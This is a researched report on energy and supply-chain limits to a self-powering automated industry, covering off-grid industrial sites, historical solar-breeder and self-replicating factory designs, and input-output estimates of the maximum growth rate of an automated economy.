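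Caixin Global (2025) likens Weiqiao's supply to an isolated grid and notes that most such grids have relied on coal because it provides steady power. Outage records for private networks are scarce, but long power cuts damage smelters, so years of production on this scale are good indirect evidence of reliability.

Weiqiao was far from automated. Its aluminium business employed about 160,000 people in the area, though only a small share would have worked in power plants. It also needed at least 26 million tonnes of coal a year, based on the consumption of a modern plant.

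The company later moved some production to Yunnan, which has plentiful hydropower. Wood Mackenzie attributes the move to pressure on Shandong to burn less coal, so it does not show that the private network had failed. One of the new smelters broke ground in December 2019 and produced its first metal within about a year, according to Mission Possible Partnership's *China Hongqiao Group*. This suggests that heavy industry can expand quickly when equipment and workers are available.

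Indonesia's captive coal plants have grown even faster. The research groups CREA and GEM (2026) count 19.3 gigawatts of captive coal power, twice as much as two years earlier. None of it connects to the national grid, and most of the growth serves nickel processing. This two-year doubling time is close to some of the energy limits calculated above, but much of the plants' equipment and finance came from China, so they did not power their own expansion.

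The Morowali Industrial Park on the island of Sulawesi processes nickel ore for stainless steel and batteries. According to *Indonesia's captive coal*, it is a joint venture between the Chinese company Tsingshan and Indonesian partners. The park has several gigawatts of coal power and roughly 80,000 workers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports plans to add 3,470 megawatts across the surrounding industrial area. The park's ore comes from nearby, but its coal is shipped from other islands.

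### Remote mines on wind and solar power

Mines far from any grid used to rely on diesel or gas, and some now get most of their electricity from wind and sun. The Bellevue gold mine in Western Australia has an average load of about 12.5 megawatts, according to *Significant milestone* (Pam, 2026). It has 27 megawatts of solar panels, 24 megawatts of wind turbines and a 33-megawatt-hour battery. *Off-grid mine runs solely on renewables for nearly a week* (Parker, 2026) reports that the mine ran on these alone for 155 hours in May 2026.

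The battery can meet average demand for only 2.6 hours, so wind must have supplied much of the power at night. The mine would need a battery about five times as large to run through a 14-hour night on solar power alone.

Wind and sun supplied 93.8 per cent of the Bellevue gold mine's electricity in February 2026, according to RenewEconomy's *Off-grid gold mine achieves record 93.8 pct renewables share over whole month*. The other 6.2 per cent equals about 42 hours of average demand. To cover shortfalls, the mine keeps 9 megawatts of diesel engines and 15 megawatts of gas engines, together almost twice its average load. Its owner is considering renewable diesel, longer-lasting storage and running non-critical equipment only when power is plentiful to get closer to 100 per cent renewable electricity over a year, according to The Progress Playbook.

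The Kathleen Valley lithium mine in Western Australia got 81 per cent of its electricity from wind and sun over a year, according to RenewEconomy. The mine has run for up to five days at a time without its gas engines, but the other 19 per cent still equals 69 days of average demand. These percentages cover only the power stations, and most mines also burn diesel in trucks and other vehicles.

Mines of this size typically employ several hundred people, many of whom fly in for shifts. Specialist companies build and run the power stations. At Kathleen Valley, the operator Zenith Energy installed 342 solar arrays prefabricated by 5B, according to PV Tech's *5B's 'Maverick' helps Australian off-grid gold mine set 101-hour renewable energy record*. Prefabrication makes installation easier to automate, but it moves much of the work to a factory that the mine does not own.

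### Ammonia production at Chifeng

The Chinese wind-turbine maker Envision has applied the same approach on a far larger scale at Chifeng, in Inner Mongolia. Its plant uses wind and solar power to split water into hydrogen, then combines the hydrogen with nitrogen from the air to make ammonia, which is mostly used in fertiliser. Envision says the site runs without the national grid (Ma, *World's largest green hydrogen-ammonia project starts operations in Inner Mongolia*).

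The plant can make 320,000 tonnes of ammonia a year. Full production would take about 3.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or an average of roughly 370 megawatts, about 30 times Bellevue's load.

Hydrogen production suits an isolated network because most of its power demand can vary with the weather. The electrolysers adjust to the available wind and sun, and surplus power goes into making liquid nitrogen, according to REGlobal. Grid-forming batteries help keep the network stable.

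Construction of Envision's ammonia plant began in April 2023, and the plant produced its first ammonia in March 2024, according to the Ammonia Energy Association's *Envision*. In the early phase, Envision tested different electrolysers and off-grid arrangements. It commissioned the full plant in July 2025 and completed its first full commercial delivery, to South Korea, in March 2026.

Chifeng's reliability is harder to judge than its size. Envision announced the power system without revealing details (engineers.scot, 2025). The production capacity it states does not show how much ammonia the plant makes in a calm, cloudy month. The number of staff is also unclear. Envision uses its own turbine, battery and electrolysis technology, but makes the equipment in other factories with materials from many suppliers.

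Other Chinese factories have been slower to give up conventional power. Industry participants told S&P Global in 2025 that coal was still cheaper than batteries for balancing solar and wind in many regions, especially for aluminium and steel producers with their own coal plants.

### Data centres that bypass the grid

AI companies are building their own power plants because a new grid connection can take years. Thomas identifies 59 American data centres that plan about 90 gigawatts of on-site generation. Only about 2 gigawatts was running in mid-2026, three-quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites. Thomas expected about 3 gigawatts to be running by the end of the year. Many of the remaining projects may never be built, but Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders.

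Small generators can start supplying power quickly. At the first Colossus site, mobile gas generators arrived in June 2024, and the first group of AI chips was running by early September. The site has since connected to the grid and kept on-site generation as a backup. Many other projects also plan to rely on generators only until they connect to the grid, then keep them as a backup.

A campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, will test off-grid operation on a larger scale, using 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2.58 gigawatts. According to Holbrook and colleagues, some isolated projects aim for 99 or 99.9 per cent availability, which allows about 88 or 9 hours without power a year. A grid connection would cut outages to about a tenth. Training a model can tolerate more interruptions than serving customers, because training can resume from a saved state.

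At the peak of construction, a large gas plant needs about one worker for every two megawatts. Running it takes fewer people, typically a few dozen for a plant with large turbines, but it needs constant maintenance. Holbrook and colleagues describe an engine that needs a partial overhaul every 20,000 hours, or about every two and a half years. On that schedule, a site with 620 engines would have to overhaul about five a week. An automated operator would need robots that could do this work and a steady supply of parts.

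Fuel supply can also delay a site with no grid connection. Project Jupiter, a data centre in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, plans 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. The site's gas pipeline was due to enter service in August 2026 but had no approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

A smaller data centre in Sparks, Nevada, runs mainly on solar panels and used car batteries. The system was available 99.2 per cent of the time during its first seven months, according to Crusoe (2026), the company that runs the computers. At that rate, it would be down for about 70 hours a year, compared with six hours for the average American grid. With the grid as a backup, availability is 99.9 per cent.

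The result applies to a small load with a large battery. Crusoe is expanding the site to 20 megawatts, nearly seven times the original computing capacity, so the original load was probably about 3 megawatts. The 63-megawatt-hour battery could run that load for about 21 hours, but it could run the larger site for only about three. The 12 megawatts of panels probably produce about 3 megawatts on average, so unless Crusoe adds more panels, most of the larger site's power will have to come from the grid.

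### What isolated sites still need from outside

These sites show that heavy industry, even aluminium smelting, can run without power from a public grid. None of them has energy closure, however, and nearly all still buy fuel, generators, panels, transformers and repair work from other companies.

The table estimates how long each kind of site could keep running if outside deliveries stopped but its staff stayed at work.

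| Site | First supply to run short | Time until output falls sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired data centre without stored fuel | Pipeline gas | Hours to days |
| Smelter or nickel works with captive coal | Coal | Weeks |
| Mine on wind, sun and backup engines | Diesel or gas for calm, dark periods | Days to weeks for steady power, longer for part-time work |
| Off-grid ammonia plant | Spare parts for electrolysers, inverters and turbines | Probably months to years |

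A growing industry also needs new power equipment, and some of it takes years to obtain.

Large gas turbines are especially scarce. In July 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In August its German competitor, Siemens Energy, reported lead times of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) puts delivery times at five years. Other equipment can arrive much sooner. Rabobank gives a range of delivery times, with fuel cells the shortest at 90 days and heavy-duty turbines the longest at three to seven years.

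The waits are mostly time spent in a queue, since building one turbine takes much less than five years. Manufacturers are expanding, and Latitude Media reports a forecast that the yearly supply of turbines and close substitutes will rise by more than 80 per cent by 2030. At that rate, counting from 2025, yearly supply would double in a little under six years. Even with very strong demand, turbine production is growing far more slowly than the energy payback of gas plants would allow.

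An automated industry could not shorten the wait for gas turbines just by adding assembly lines, because only a few foundries can make the blades for the hottest part of the turbine. These blades are hollow nickel-alloy castings, often grown as single crystals. A site that ran on solar panels and batteries could avoid this bottleneck.

A site that runs on its own power would still need transformers to raise and lower voltage between its generators and machines. In 2025, buyers commonly waited two to four years for large transformers, and Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50 per cent by 2030. The cores of large transformers need special steel with carefully aligned crystals, and workers still wind many of the coils by hand. Using many small transformers instead would make production easier to automate. Electronic converters could replace some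 transformers, but only if the site could make the power semiconductors they contain.

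## Past designs for solar factories that power their own expansion

Since the 1970s, engineers have designed factories that would make their own solar panels and use some of them to power their expansion. In theory, most of these factories could produce enough energy to grow, but none of the designs led to a factory that made panels from raw materials using only its own power.

### Solarex's solar breeder

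The American panel maker Solarex studied such a factory in 1977 for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which was running a US government programme to make solar panels cheaper. *Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays* (Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues, 1977) calls the factory a solar breeder. The breeder would turn quartz into panels using electricity from its own array, keep some panels to enlarge the array, and sell the rest.

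The breeder would buy its machinery and most of its other materials. Solarex counted the energy used to produce these purchases, and the first panels and batteries, as energy that had to be made up for. The panels the breeder sold would do this as they generated electricity for their owners.

Solarex calculated that, in average American sunshine, solar panels would take 6.4 years to generate as much energy as was used to make them, or 3.8 years under more favourable conditions (Lindmayer 1977). The longer figure implies that a kilowatt of panels took about 10,100 kilowatt-hours to make, 14 times as much as now. Half of that energy went into purifying the silicon, which took about 540 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 60 in a present-day Siemens plant. The figures for machinery are rough because Solarex assumed 6.67 kilowatt-hours of embodied energy for every dollar of the machinery's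 price.

Even these panels would have returned about three times the energy invested in them over 20 years. If a breeder made everything itself and reinvested all its output with no lag, it could have doubled in about 4.7 years. But it would have had to keep almost a third of its panels to replace old ones.

Solarex also worked out how long a breeder of constant size would take to repay its energy debt:

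crossover time = N + √(N² + 2 × N × D + 2 × D²)

D is the part of the payback time due to energy from the breeder's own array, and N is the part due to energy embodied in purchases. If the breeder makes everything itself, N is zero and the crossover time is 1.4 times the payback time, or nine years for the 1977 panels. Crossover takes longer than payback because the most recently sold panels have had little time to generate energy. If the array supplies only a third of the energy, the formula gives 1.7 times the payback time, although the figure in the report is twice the payback time.

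A growing breeder was too complicated for a formula, so Solarex wrote a computer model with up to nine production steps, batteries, daily weather and stocks of unfinished goods between steps. In the model, the last steps shut down first when the batteries ran low, but an arc furnace could finish any run it had started.

The team used the model to test several growth plans with improved technology that it expected soon. When the breeder added 500 kilowatts of panels a year, its array levelled off at about ten times its original size, because old panels then wore out as fast as new ones arrived. When it kept 20 per cent of its output, the array went on growing, but the energy debt, which is the energy borrowed in the form of materials and machines, rose nearly as fast as the energy from sold panels. At 30 per cent, the debt stayed larger than the energy returned throughout the 30-year simulation,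 even though the breeder had enough electricity of its own to grow quickly.

Solarex hoped to shorten the energy payback time to 2.8 years by casting cells from metallurgical silicon, which would eliminate the need for a purification plant. A fully self-supplying breeder could then have doubled its capacity in just under two years. However, impurities make cells less efficient, and the industry kept purifying its silicon.

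The company later built a factory called the Solar Breeder in Frederick, Maryland. It opened in the early 1980s with about 200 kilowatts of panels on its roof. Based on a 1977 estimate of the energy needed to make panels, the roof could have powered the production of only about 31 kilowatts of panels a year from raw materials. The factory avoided the most energy-intensive step by buying purified silicon, but it eventually made megawatts of solar products a year, so the roof could have supplied only a small part of the energy needed to make them. BP, a later owner, ended production there in 2010 and moved it to cheaper locations.

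### NASA's lunar factory

The lunar factory NASA proposed in 1980 would have made far more of what it needed than the solar breeder would. A seed of about 100 tonnes would mine lunar soil and make a copy of itself, including new solar cells, within a year. If every copy did the same, there would be about a thousand factories after ten years. Freitas's conditions for a credible design include reasonable growth rates and launch facilities that could exist within two or three decades.

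A simple estimate suggests that energy would not have prevented this growth. If machinery takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, as assumed earlier for solar factories, a 100-tonne copy takes about 2,800 megawatt-hours, or an average of 320 kilowatts over the year. Flat panels near the lunar equator receive an average of about 430 watts of sunlight per square metre, including the two-week nights, so 7,400 square metres of panels would be enough at 10 per cent efficiency. Extracting metals from lunar soil could take several times as much energy, but even five times as much would need less than four hectares of panels.

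NASA never built the factory. It would have needed robots that could make and repair every kind of machine in it, including other robots.

### Auxons

In 1992 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt began designing a similar system for deserts on Earth, which they published in 1995. They called its robots auxons, from the Greek word for "to grow". According to Bass in *Robot, Build Thyself*, some auxons would scrape up an inch of soil and others would carry it to electric furnaces. Still others would shape the resulting metals and silicon into panels, machine parts and more auxons. After an initial supply of silicon and carbon, the colony would bring in almost nothing.

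Freitas and Merkle describe robots 10 to 30 centimetres long that would run on a grid of ceramic tracks one metre apart. The tracks would also carry the robots' electricity, and kilns eight metres long would make new track. With about one robot for every ten square metres, a colony covering a million square kilometres would have about 100 billion robots.

The chemistry had to work without scarce ingredients. Ordinary aluminium smelting uses a fluoride salt, and fluorine is too rare in desert soil. Lackner and Wendt instead planned a ten-step cycle at temperatures of up to 2,300 °C:

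1. Hot silicon takes the oxygen from compounds of iron, magnesium, sodium and potassium in the soil, which frees the metals and turns the silicon into quartz.
2. Carbon takes the oxygen from the quartz, which gives silicon again and carbon monoxide.
3. Hydrogen reacts with the carbon monoxide to give carbon and water.
4. Electricity splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen returns to the cycle.

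Carbon also removes the oxygen from aluminium oxide. Industry had already tried most of these reactions. Reynolds Metals, for example, ran a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon, but the method cost too much.

Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt never showed that a colony could make all its own materials. The proposal lists what the soil contains but not what the robots, furnaces or chip factories would contain. Lackner and Wendt also acknowledged that hydrogen could easily leak from equipment at 1,800 °C. Other designers of self-replicating factories preferred to dissolve the soil in hydrofluoric acid, which works at lower temperatures and leaves fewer impurities.

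A growing colony has a limited energy supply, so any energy it spends on poor ore slows its growth. Bass writes that poor ore is no problem for a system with unlimited energy, which might be true of a finished colony. Ordinary rock contains about 60 grams of copper per tonne, so a growing colony would need about 17,000 tonnes of rock to get a tonne of copper. Melting that much rock takes over 30,000 gigajoules, roughly a thousand times what a mine and smelter now use per tonne of copper. Lackner and Wendt were therefore right to rely on common elements, which would let the colony use most of the material it processed.

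Bass reports that one of their colonies covering a million square kilometres would produce 25 times the world's electricity. The world generated about 13,000 terawatt-hours a year at the time, so each square metre would produce an average of 37 watts, or 325 kilowatt-hours a year, which is realistic for panels in a desert. Bass also expects a colony on the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to meet the electricity needs of the United States. That would take about 46 watts per square metre, which is slightly optimistic.

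Bass gives a doubling time of six months, and Freitas and Merkle give three to six months. With full reinvestment and no lag, a six-month doubling time leaves about 234 kilowatt-hours to build each new square metre, and a three-month doubling time leaves about 117. This energy has to cover panels, tracks, robots and furnaces.

An inch of soil weighs about 40 kilograms per square metre. Splitting all of it into its elements would take at least 160 kilowatt-hours, more than the three-month energy budget. Most of the soil would therefore have to become glass and ceramic, which take much less energy to make.

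A doubling time of six months is plausible with current panels. A square metre of panel now takes about 165 kilowatt-hours to make. If the colony used 5 kilograms of ceramic track and half a kilogram of robots per square metre, making them would take about 20 kilowatt-hours more, for a total of 185. The doubling time would then be just under five months without lag, or about six and a half with a three-month lag. Including furnaces and chip factories would lengthen it further. Panels took far more energy to make in 1995, so the estimate looks more plausible now than it did then. A three-month doubling time would require much lighter panels, such as those in Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), which describes a design that doubles within weeks.

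Bass also writes, mistakenly, that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years if it doubled every six months (see the table).

| Area to cover | Doublings needed | Time at 3 months each | Time at 6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Sands Missile Range (8,300 km²) | 20.6 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 million km² | 27.5 | 7 years | 14 years |
| North America (24.7 million km²) | 32.1 | 8 years | 16 years |

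MIT Technology Review's *One man's two-decade quest to suck greenhouse gas out of the sky* (2019) quotes the original paper's claim that a colony could reach "continental size in less than a decade". A colony that doubled every six months would cover about 5,600 square kilometres in ten years. To cover North America in that time, it would have to double every 3.7 months, so the claim is possible only near the fast end of the paper's range of doubling times.

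Lackner and Wendt estimated that developing the system would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. In 1995 they hoped to start designing prototypes within months. But self-replicating machines still did not exist when MIT Technology Review profiled Lackner in 2019. By then he had long since turned to capturing carbon dioxide from the air, one of the jobs he had planned for the auxons.

### The Sahara Solar Breeder

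In 2010 Japanese and Algerian universities began a project to make solar silicon from desert sand. JST, the Japanese science agency that helped fund it, uses "solar breeder" to mean a silicon factory combined with a solar power station. A few silicon factories would supply material for panels, and the panels would power the construction of more factories. The goal was to supply half of the world's energy by 2050, according to Physics Today's *Saharan sand and sun may one day power half the world* (2010).

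Supplying 7 terawatts, about half of the energy that consumers now use, would take roughly 28 terawatts of desert panels. To reach that capacity from a 100-megawatt station in 2015, the project would have had to double in size about every two years. The panels could have supplied the energy for this growth by putting about 40 per cent of their output into making more panels, if each took a year to generate the energy used to make it and started running half a year after that energy was used.

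Silicon purity and money were harder problems. The project's leader, Hideomi Koinuma, wanted to improve the Siemens process but said he needed custom furnaces and "more money", according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Green Energy Dream Grows in the Sahara* (2011). The project received about $1 million a year, whereas a commercial polysilicon plant can cost hundreds of millions. The article also reports doubts about the superconducting cables that were to carry power to Europe, but factories beside the panels could have grown without them.

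The project ended on schedule in 2015 and cost 338 million yen. *Internal Ex-Post Evaluation for Technical Cooperation Project* (2021), by the Japanese aid agency JICA, reports that researchers made silicon from sand, installed a test plant in June 2015, and tested five types of solar cell for at least two years. Japan supplied solar panels. JICA rated the project highly satisfactory and said that it had verified that expanding the breeder was feasible. But the evaluation describes no factory that turned the silicon into panels and no solar plant that powered the silicon production. A research centre in Algiers continued to use the test plant and study silicon crystals.

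### A panel factory beside a solar farm

The American equipment maker Spire used the word "breeder" more loosely, for a factory that did not have to run on its own power. *The solar breeder factory* (Hebert, Nowlan and colleagues, 2010) proposed a factory that would make 25 megawatts of panels a year beside a growing solar farm, which would feed the grid. Making the panels there was meant to save money on packing, shipping and sales, and to allow panels too large to transport easily.

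Applied Cost Modeling's *Manufacturing Cost Advantages of "Solar Breeder" Factories* (2013) estimates costs for a similar 40-megawatt factory and assumes that the factory buys finished cells for 1.20 dollars per watt. Its panels would cost 1.81 dollars per watt, almost the same as ordinary panels, and the cells make up two-thirds of that cost. The factory's panels are larger than ordinary ones, which was expected to save 0.30 to 0.55 dollars per watt in installation.

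Spire apparently never built such a factory. Chinese panels now sell for little more than 10 cents a watt, so a whole panel costs less than Spire hoped to save on installation.

The factory would have done little of the energy-intensive work. Final assembly and wiring now take about 25 of the 710 kilowatt-hours needed to make each kilowatt of panels. But the solar farm could have powered much more. Making 25 megawatts of panels a year from quartz, sand and ore now takes about 18 gigawatt-hours. About 10 megawatts of panels at a sunny site would generate that much in a year, and the factory could have made those panels in five months.

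### Why nobody closed the loop

Energy was a serious obstacle only for Solarex, whose panels took so long to generate the energy used to make them that a breeder would have grown slowly. That problem has since largely disappeared. For companies, the main obstacle was cost. Making a kilowatt of panels takes about 390 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs 2 to 4 cents per watt of panels at ordinary industrial prices. A manufacturer that generated all its own power could save no more than that. Making its own glass, aluminium and machinery on a small scale would probably cost much more than buying them, but an industry with no outside suppliers would have to do so whatever the cost.

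Solarex and the Sahara project relied on human staff, so their results give little evidence about whether machines could do the work alone. The lunar factory and the auxons depended on full automation, and no one has yet built robots that can make all their own parts.

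## Growth limits for a whole automated economy with present technology

A solar industry that doubles its output of panels also has to double its glassworks, smelters and machine-tool factories, and building those takes energy too. The growth formula for a single type of generator leaves out these factories, so a whole automated economy must grow more slowly than its generators alone could. Government statistics on what each industry buys and owns can be used to estimate the difference.

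### An economy with two products

A model economy makes only energy and machines, and nothing in it wears out. Making a machine takes 100 units of energy. A machine in a power station produces 100 units of energy a year, and a machine in a factory makes four new machines a year.

If the economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest with 80 in power stations and 20 in factories. The power stations then produce 8,000 units of energy a year, exactly enough for the 80 new machines the factories can make. The stock of machines grows at a rate of 80 per cent a year and doubles in about ten months. Any other split is slower. With 50 machines in each role, the power stations would produce enough energy for only 50 new machines a year, and most of the factory machines would be idle. With 90 in power stations, the factories could make only 40 new machines a year.

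A power machine takes a year to produce the energy for another one, while a factory machine takes three months to make a copy of itself. In this economy the two payback times add up to 1.25 years, so the maximum growth rate is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8 a year. The table shows what happens if one of the sectors improves.

| Change | Maximum growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Factories work twice as fast | 89% |
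| Factories work infinitely fast | 100% |
| Power stations produce twice as much | 133% |
| Energy is free | 400% |

The economy cannot grow by more than 100 per cent a year, however fast the factories become, because building each new power machine takes a year's output from an existing one. The sector that takes longest to reproduce itself therefore limits the growth of all the others. Wear is subtracted from the growth rate, so if a tenth of the machines wore out each year, growth would fall from 80 to 70 per cent.

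### From two products to 398

Real economies have far more products. An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. For aluminium, for example, it shows how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of metal. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used his tables in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

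The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of such an economy. On its fastest path, every product satisfies the same equation:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × amount built into equipment and buildings

Only one mix of industries reaches the highest possible g, just as only the 80–20 split did in the example.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the American tables for 2017, the most recent available. Part 1 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) covers 398 sectors and about $34 trillion of capital, including roads and water systems. In the basic calculation there is no foreign trade, and all output goes into growth.

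In Binder's scenario, robots and computers replace all workers. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, works around the clock and does the physical work of about four people, and that a server costs $425,000, including its share of a data centre, and does the thinking of about 130 people. In the mix of output that grows fastest, robots and data centres make up only about 2 per cent, while construction rises from 5 to 20 per cent of the economy and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent.

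In Binder's Part 1 table, with factories running around the clock, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 to 18 months. Binder writes in his later article that such an increase would not affect growth significantly, but the effect in his table is larger than that.

Binder argues that the tables' entries are detailed enough to follow physical quantities closely, even though they record dollars and growth depends on tonnes and kilowatt-hours. Price levels also cancel out. If the price of steel doubled, every industry would spend twice as much on it, but each dollar of steel would take half as much ore and energy to make, so g would stay the same.

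This reply works only if a dollar buys the same thing in every industry, but many sectors combine very different products. The capital data are the weaker part because they cover only about 70 broad industry groups, and each of the 398 sectors takes its group's average capital requirement. A product that needs unusually expensive factories can therefore look easier to expand than it is.

Other countries' tables give broadly similar results. With free labour and current working hours, Binder's estimates range from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France, compared with 0.54 for the United States. The range excludes Britain and Ireland, where he considers the data unreliable.

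### Present fuels and solar power

Binder later repeated the calculation without offices and other capital that exists only for human workers. This version assumes that factories run around the clock, except for normal maintenance.

| Energy supply | Maximum growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present fuels | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Present fuels, if energy were free | about 1.5 | about 6 months |
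| Everything electric, with solar power | 0.48 | 17 months |

With present fuels, energy limits growth only modestly. Even if it were free, the doubling time would fall by less than two months. Switching to solar power makes the doubling time more than twice as long. The next table shows why by listing how many years each sector would need to make the amount of its own product needed to duplicate the sector, including what its suppliers use.

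| Sector | Present fuels | Electric, with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Power generation | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Computing | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Hundreds of short payback times add up along the supply chain and limit the fuel-burning economy's growth rate to 1.15 a year. That rate corresponds to a payback time of 0.87 years for the whole economy, about eight times as long as for the slowest sector in the table, so no single sector comes close to setting the limit. In the solar economy, power generation alone would cap growth at 0.64 a year, and the other sectors lower it to 0.48.

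The rule from the two-product economy roughly reproduces this result. With free energy, the economy's payback time is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67 years. Adding 1.57 years for solar power gives 2.24 years, or growth of 0.45 a year.

Binder's energy payback time for solar power is 1.57 years, while adding up the energy in a plant's materials gives 0.7 to 1.3 years. Binder's figure is higher partly because input-output tables include services and small suppliers. American solar plants are also expensive, and a method based on dollars counts the higher price as extra energy. The true payback time for an automated industry is probably shorter than 1.57 years.

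Part 1 gives lower figures for present fuels mainly because it includes the offices. Its maximum growth rate is 0.79 a year without lags. Adding a six-month lag for buildings, a one-month lag for equipment and doubled mining costs lowers this to 0.59, a doubling in 14 months. Part 3 excludes the offices but includes lags, based on the fastest demonstrated building times, and gets 0.88. The figure of 1.15 therefore appears to leave lags out.

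Part 3 also examines faster methods that need no new technology. The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machinery that takes a lot of capital to build. Cheap robot labour would make some of the older methods attractive again. Better management and lighter, shorter-lived equipment would also speed up growth. With these changes, Binder's central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy would double in four to eight months. The allowance for lighter equipment is the least certain part, because it uses limits that the AI model Claude estimated without measurements. These rates also assume present fuels. In a solar economy, better factories would help much less, since power generation would still be the main constraint.

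### Solar power, storage and nuclear power

Part 1 separately compares energy sources using US government projections of their cost. Each row of the table describes a hypothetical grid with a single power source and no construction lag.

| Energy supply | Growth at 2023 costs | At 2030 costs | At 2035 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 12 months |
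| Solar with 4-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 18 months |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 17 months |

Part 1's rates for solar power without storage are higher than the later figure of 0.48, even though Part 1 still includes the offices. Binder does not reconcile the two results, but there are reasons to think the earlier rates are too high.

The calculation assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel in every industry. An electric motor can come close to that when it replaces an engine, but electricity saves less energy when it supplies heat or drives chemical reactions. Using electricity would save only about a third of the energy needed to make steel from ore, and none of the energy needed to make cement. The fastest-growing economy would make far more metal than the present one, so the three-to-one ratio understates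 how much electricity it would need.

The first row also has factories running around the clock on power that is available only by day. It omits the extra machinery that daytime-only production would need. The row with batteries is therefore more realistic.

A reader of Part 1 objected that four hours of batteries are not nearly enough for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. How much this matters depends on whether the four hours are measured at the panels' full rated power or at average demand. At full rated power, the battery stores 4 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of panels, slightly more than the 3.3 that a constant load needs at a desert site. But if the battery covers only four hours of average demand, a 14-hour night would need 3.5 times as much storage. By the rule of adding payback times, that would lengthen the doubling time at 2030 costs from 18 months to almost three years.

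On the more favourable reading, batteries add about 0.75 years to the payback time of the whole economy. Adding this to Binder's later solar result gives a growth rate of about 0.35 a year, or a doubling time of about two years. This agrees with his statement that electrification at present costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

Adding up materials gives a faster result. Solar panels and lithium iron phosphate batteries for a desert site have a payback time of about 1.1 years. Combined with the 0.67 years for the rest of the economy, this allows growth of about 0.56 a year, or a doubling in 15 months. An average lag of half a year would lengthen this doubling time from 15 to 18 months, and the earlier estimate from 24 to 27 months.

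At 2030 costs, nuclear power looks slightly better than solar power with batteries only because the table leaves out the long time reactors take to build.

### Chip factories

Computing has the shortest payback time in Binder's table, yet chip factories are among the most complicated factories. Another reader argued that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, because the chip industry has long lead times and a very complex supply chain. The obstacle might appear only after several doublings, once existing capacity ran out.

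Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. An economy designed for growth could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He concedes that he has not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. This is quite possible, because the coarse capital data assign a chip factory the same capital requirement per dollar of output as the average electronics plant.

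A rough calculation supports his point about lead times. If an average of three years passes between investing in a chip factory and its first output, the lag raises the effective capital cost of chip factories about elevenfold in an economy growing at 0.79 a year. In Binder's case with tenfold costs for both robots and computing, the economy still grows at 0.46 a year, and at that rate the same lag would raise the cost only fourfold. Slow construction would therefore reduce growth without stopping it.

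This calculation assumes that money and robots are enough to build another chip factory. Some of the equipment comes from very few suppliers, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. If automated factories could not make those machines, the economy would have to use older chips, which need more energy for the same work. American input-output tables show little about this problem because the model treats imported goods as if American industry made them.

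The number of chips needed is also very uncertain. Binder's figure of 130 workers per server comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. On the central estimate, replacing one worker takes about $3,300 of computing equipment and an average of about 90 watts. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, replacing one worker would take $3.3 million of equipment and about 90 kilowatts, so energy would also become a much tighter constraint. Binder accepts that needing that much computing could slow growth strongly, but he expects any such period to be short because AI keeps getting cheaper to run.

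### Consumption and the present economy

The maximum rates assume nobody consumes anything. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months instead of about every 10. Part 1 uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against consumption later. If they discount the future by about 10 per cent a year, the growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, and the economy doubles in just over two years.

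Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year, one that reinvests everything will produce more than twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half. This is a reasonable argument about rivals, but it does not show that governments or voters would choose to compete this way. An industry with no people to supply would not have to divide its output between consumption and reinvestment, though its computers would still use energy for purposes other than growth.

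The present economy also has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. Part 2 of the series models the shift to a suitable mix while keeping consumption at its current level. Machinery and metal production can double within months because the economy now makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy is the slowest important sector to expand because it is already a large industry and its plants need a lot of capital.

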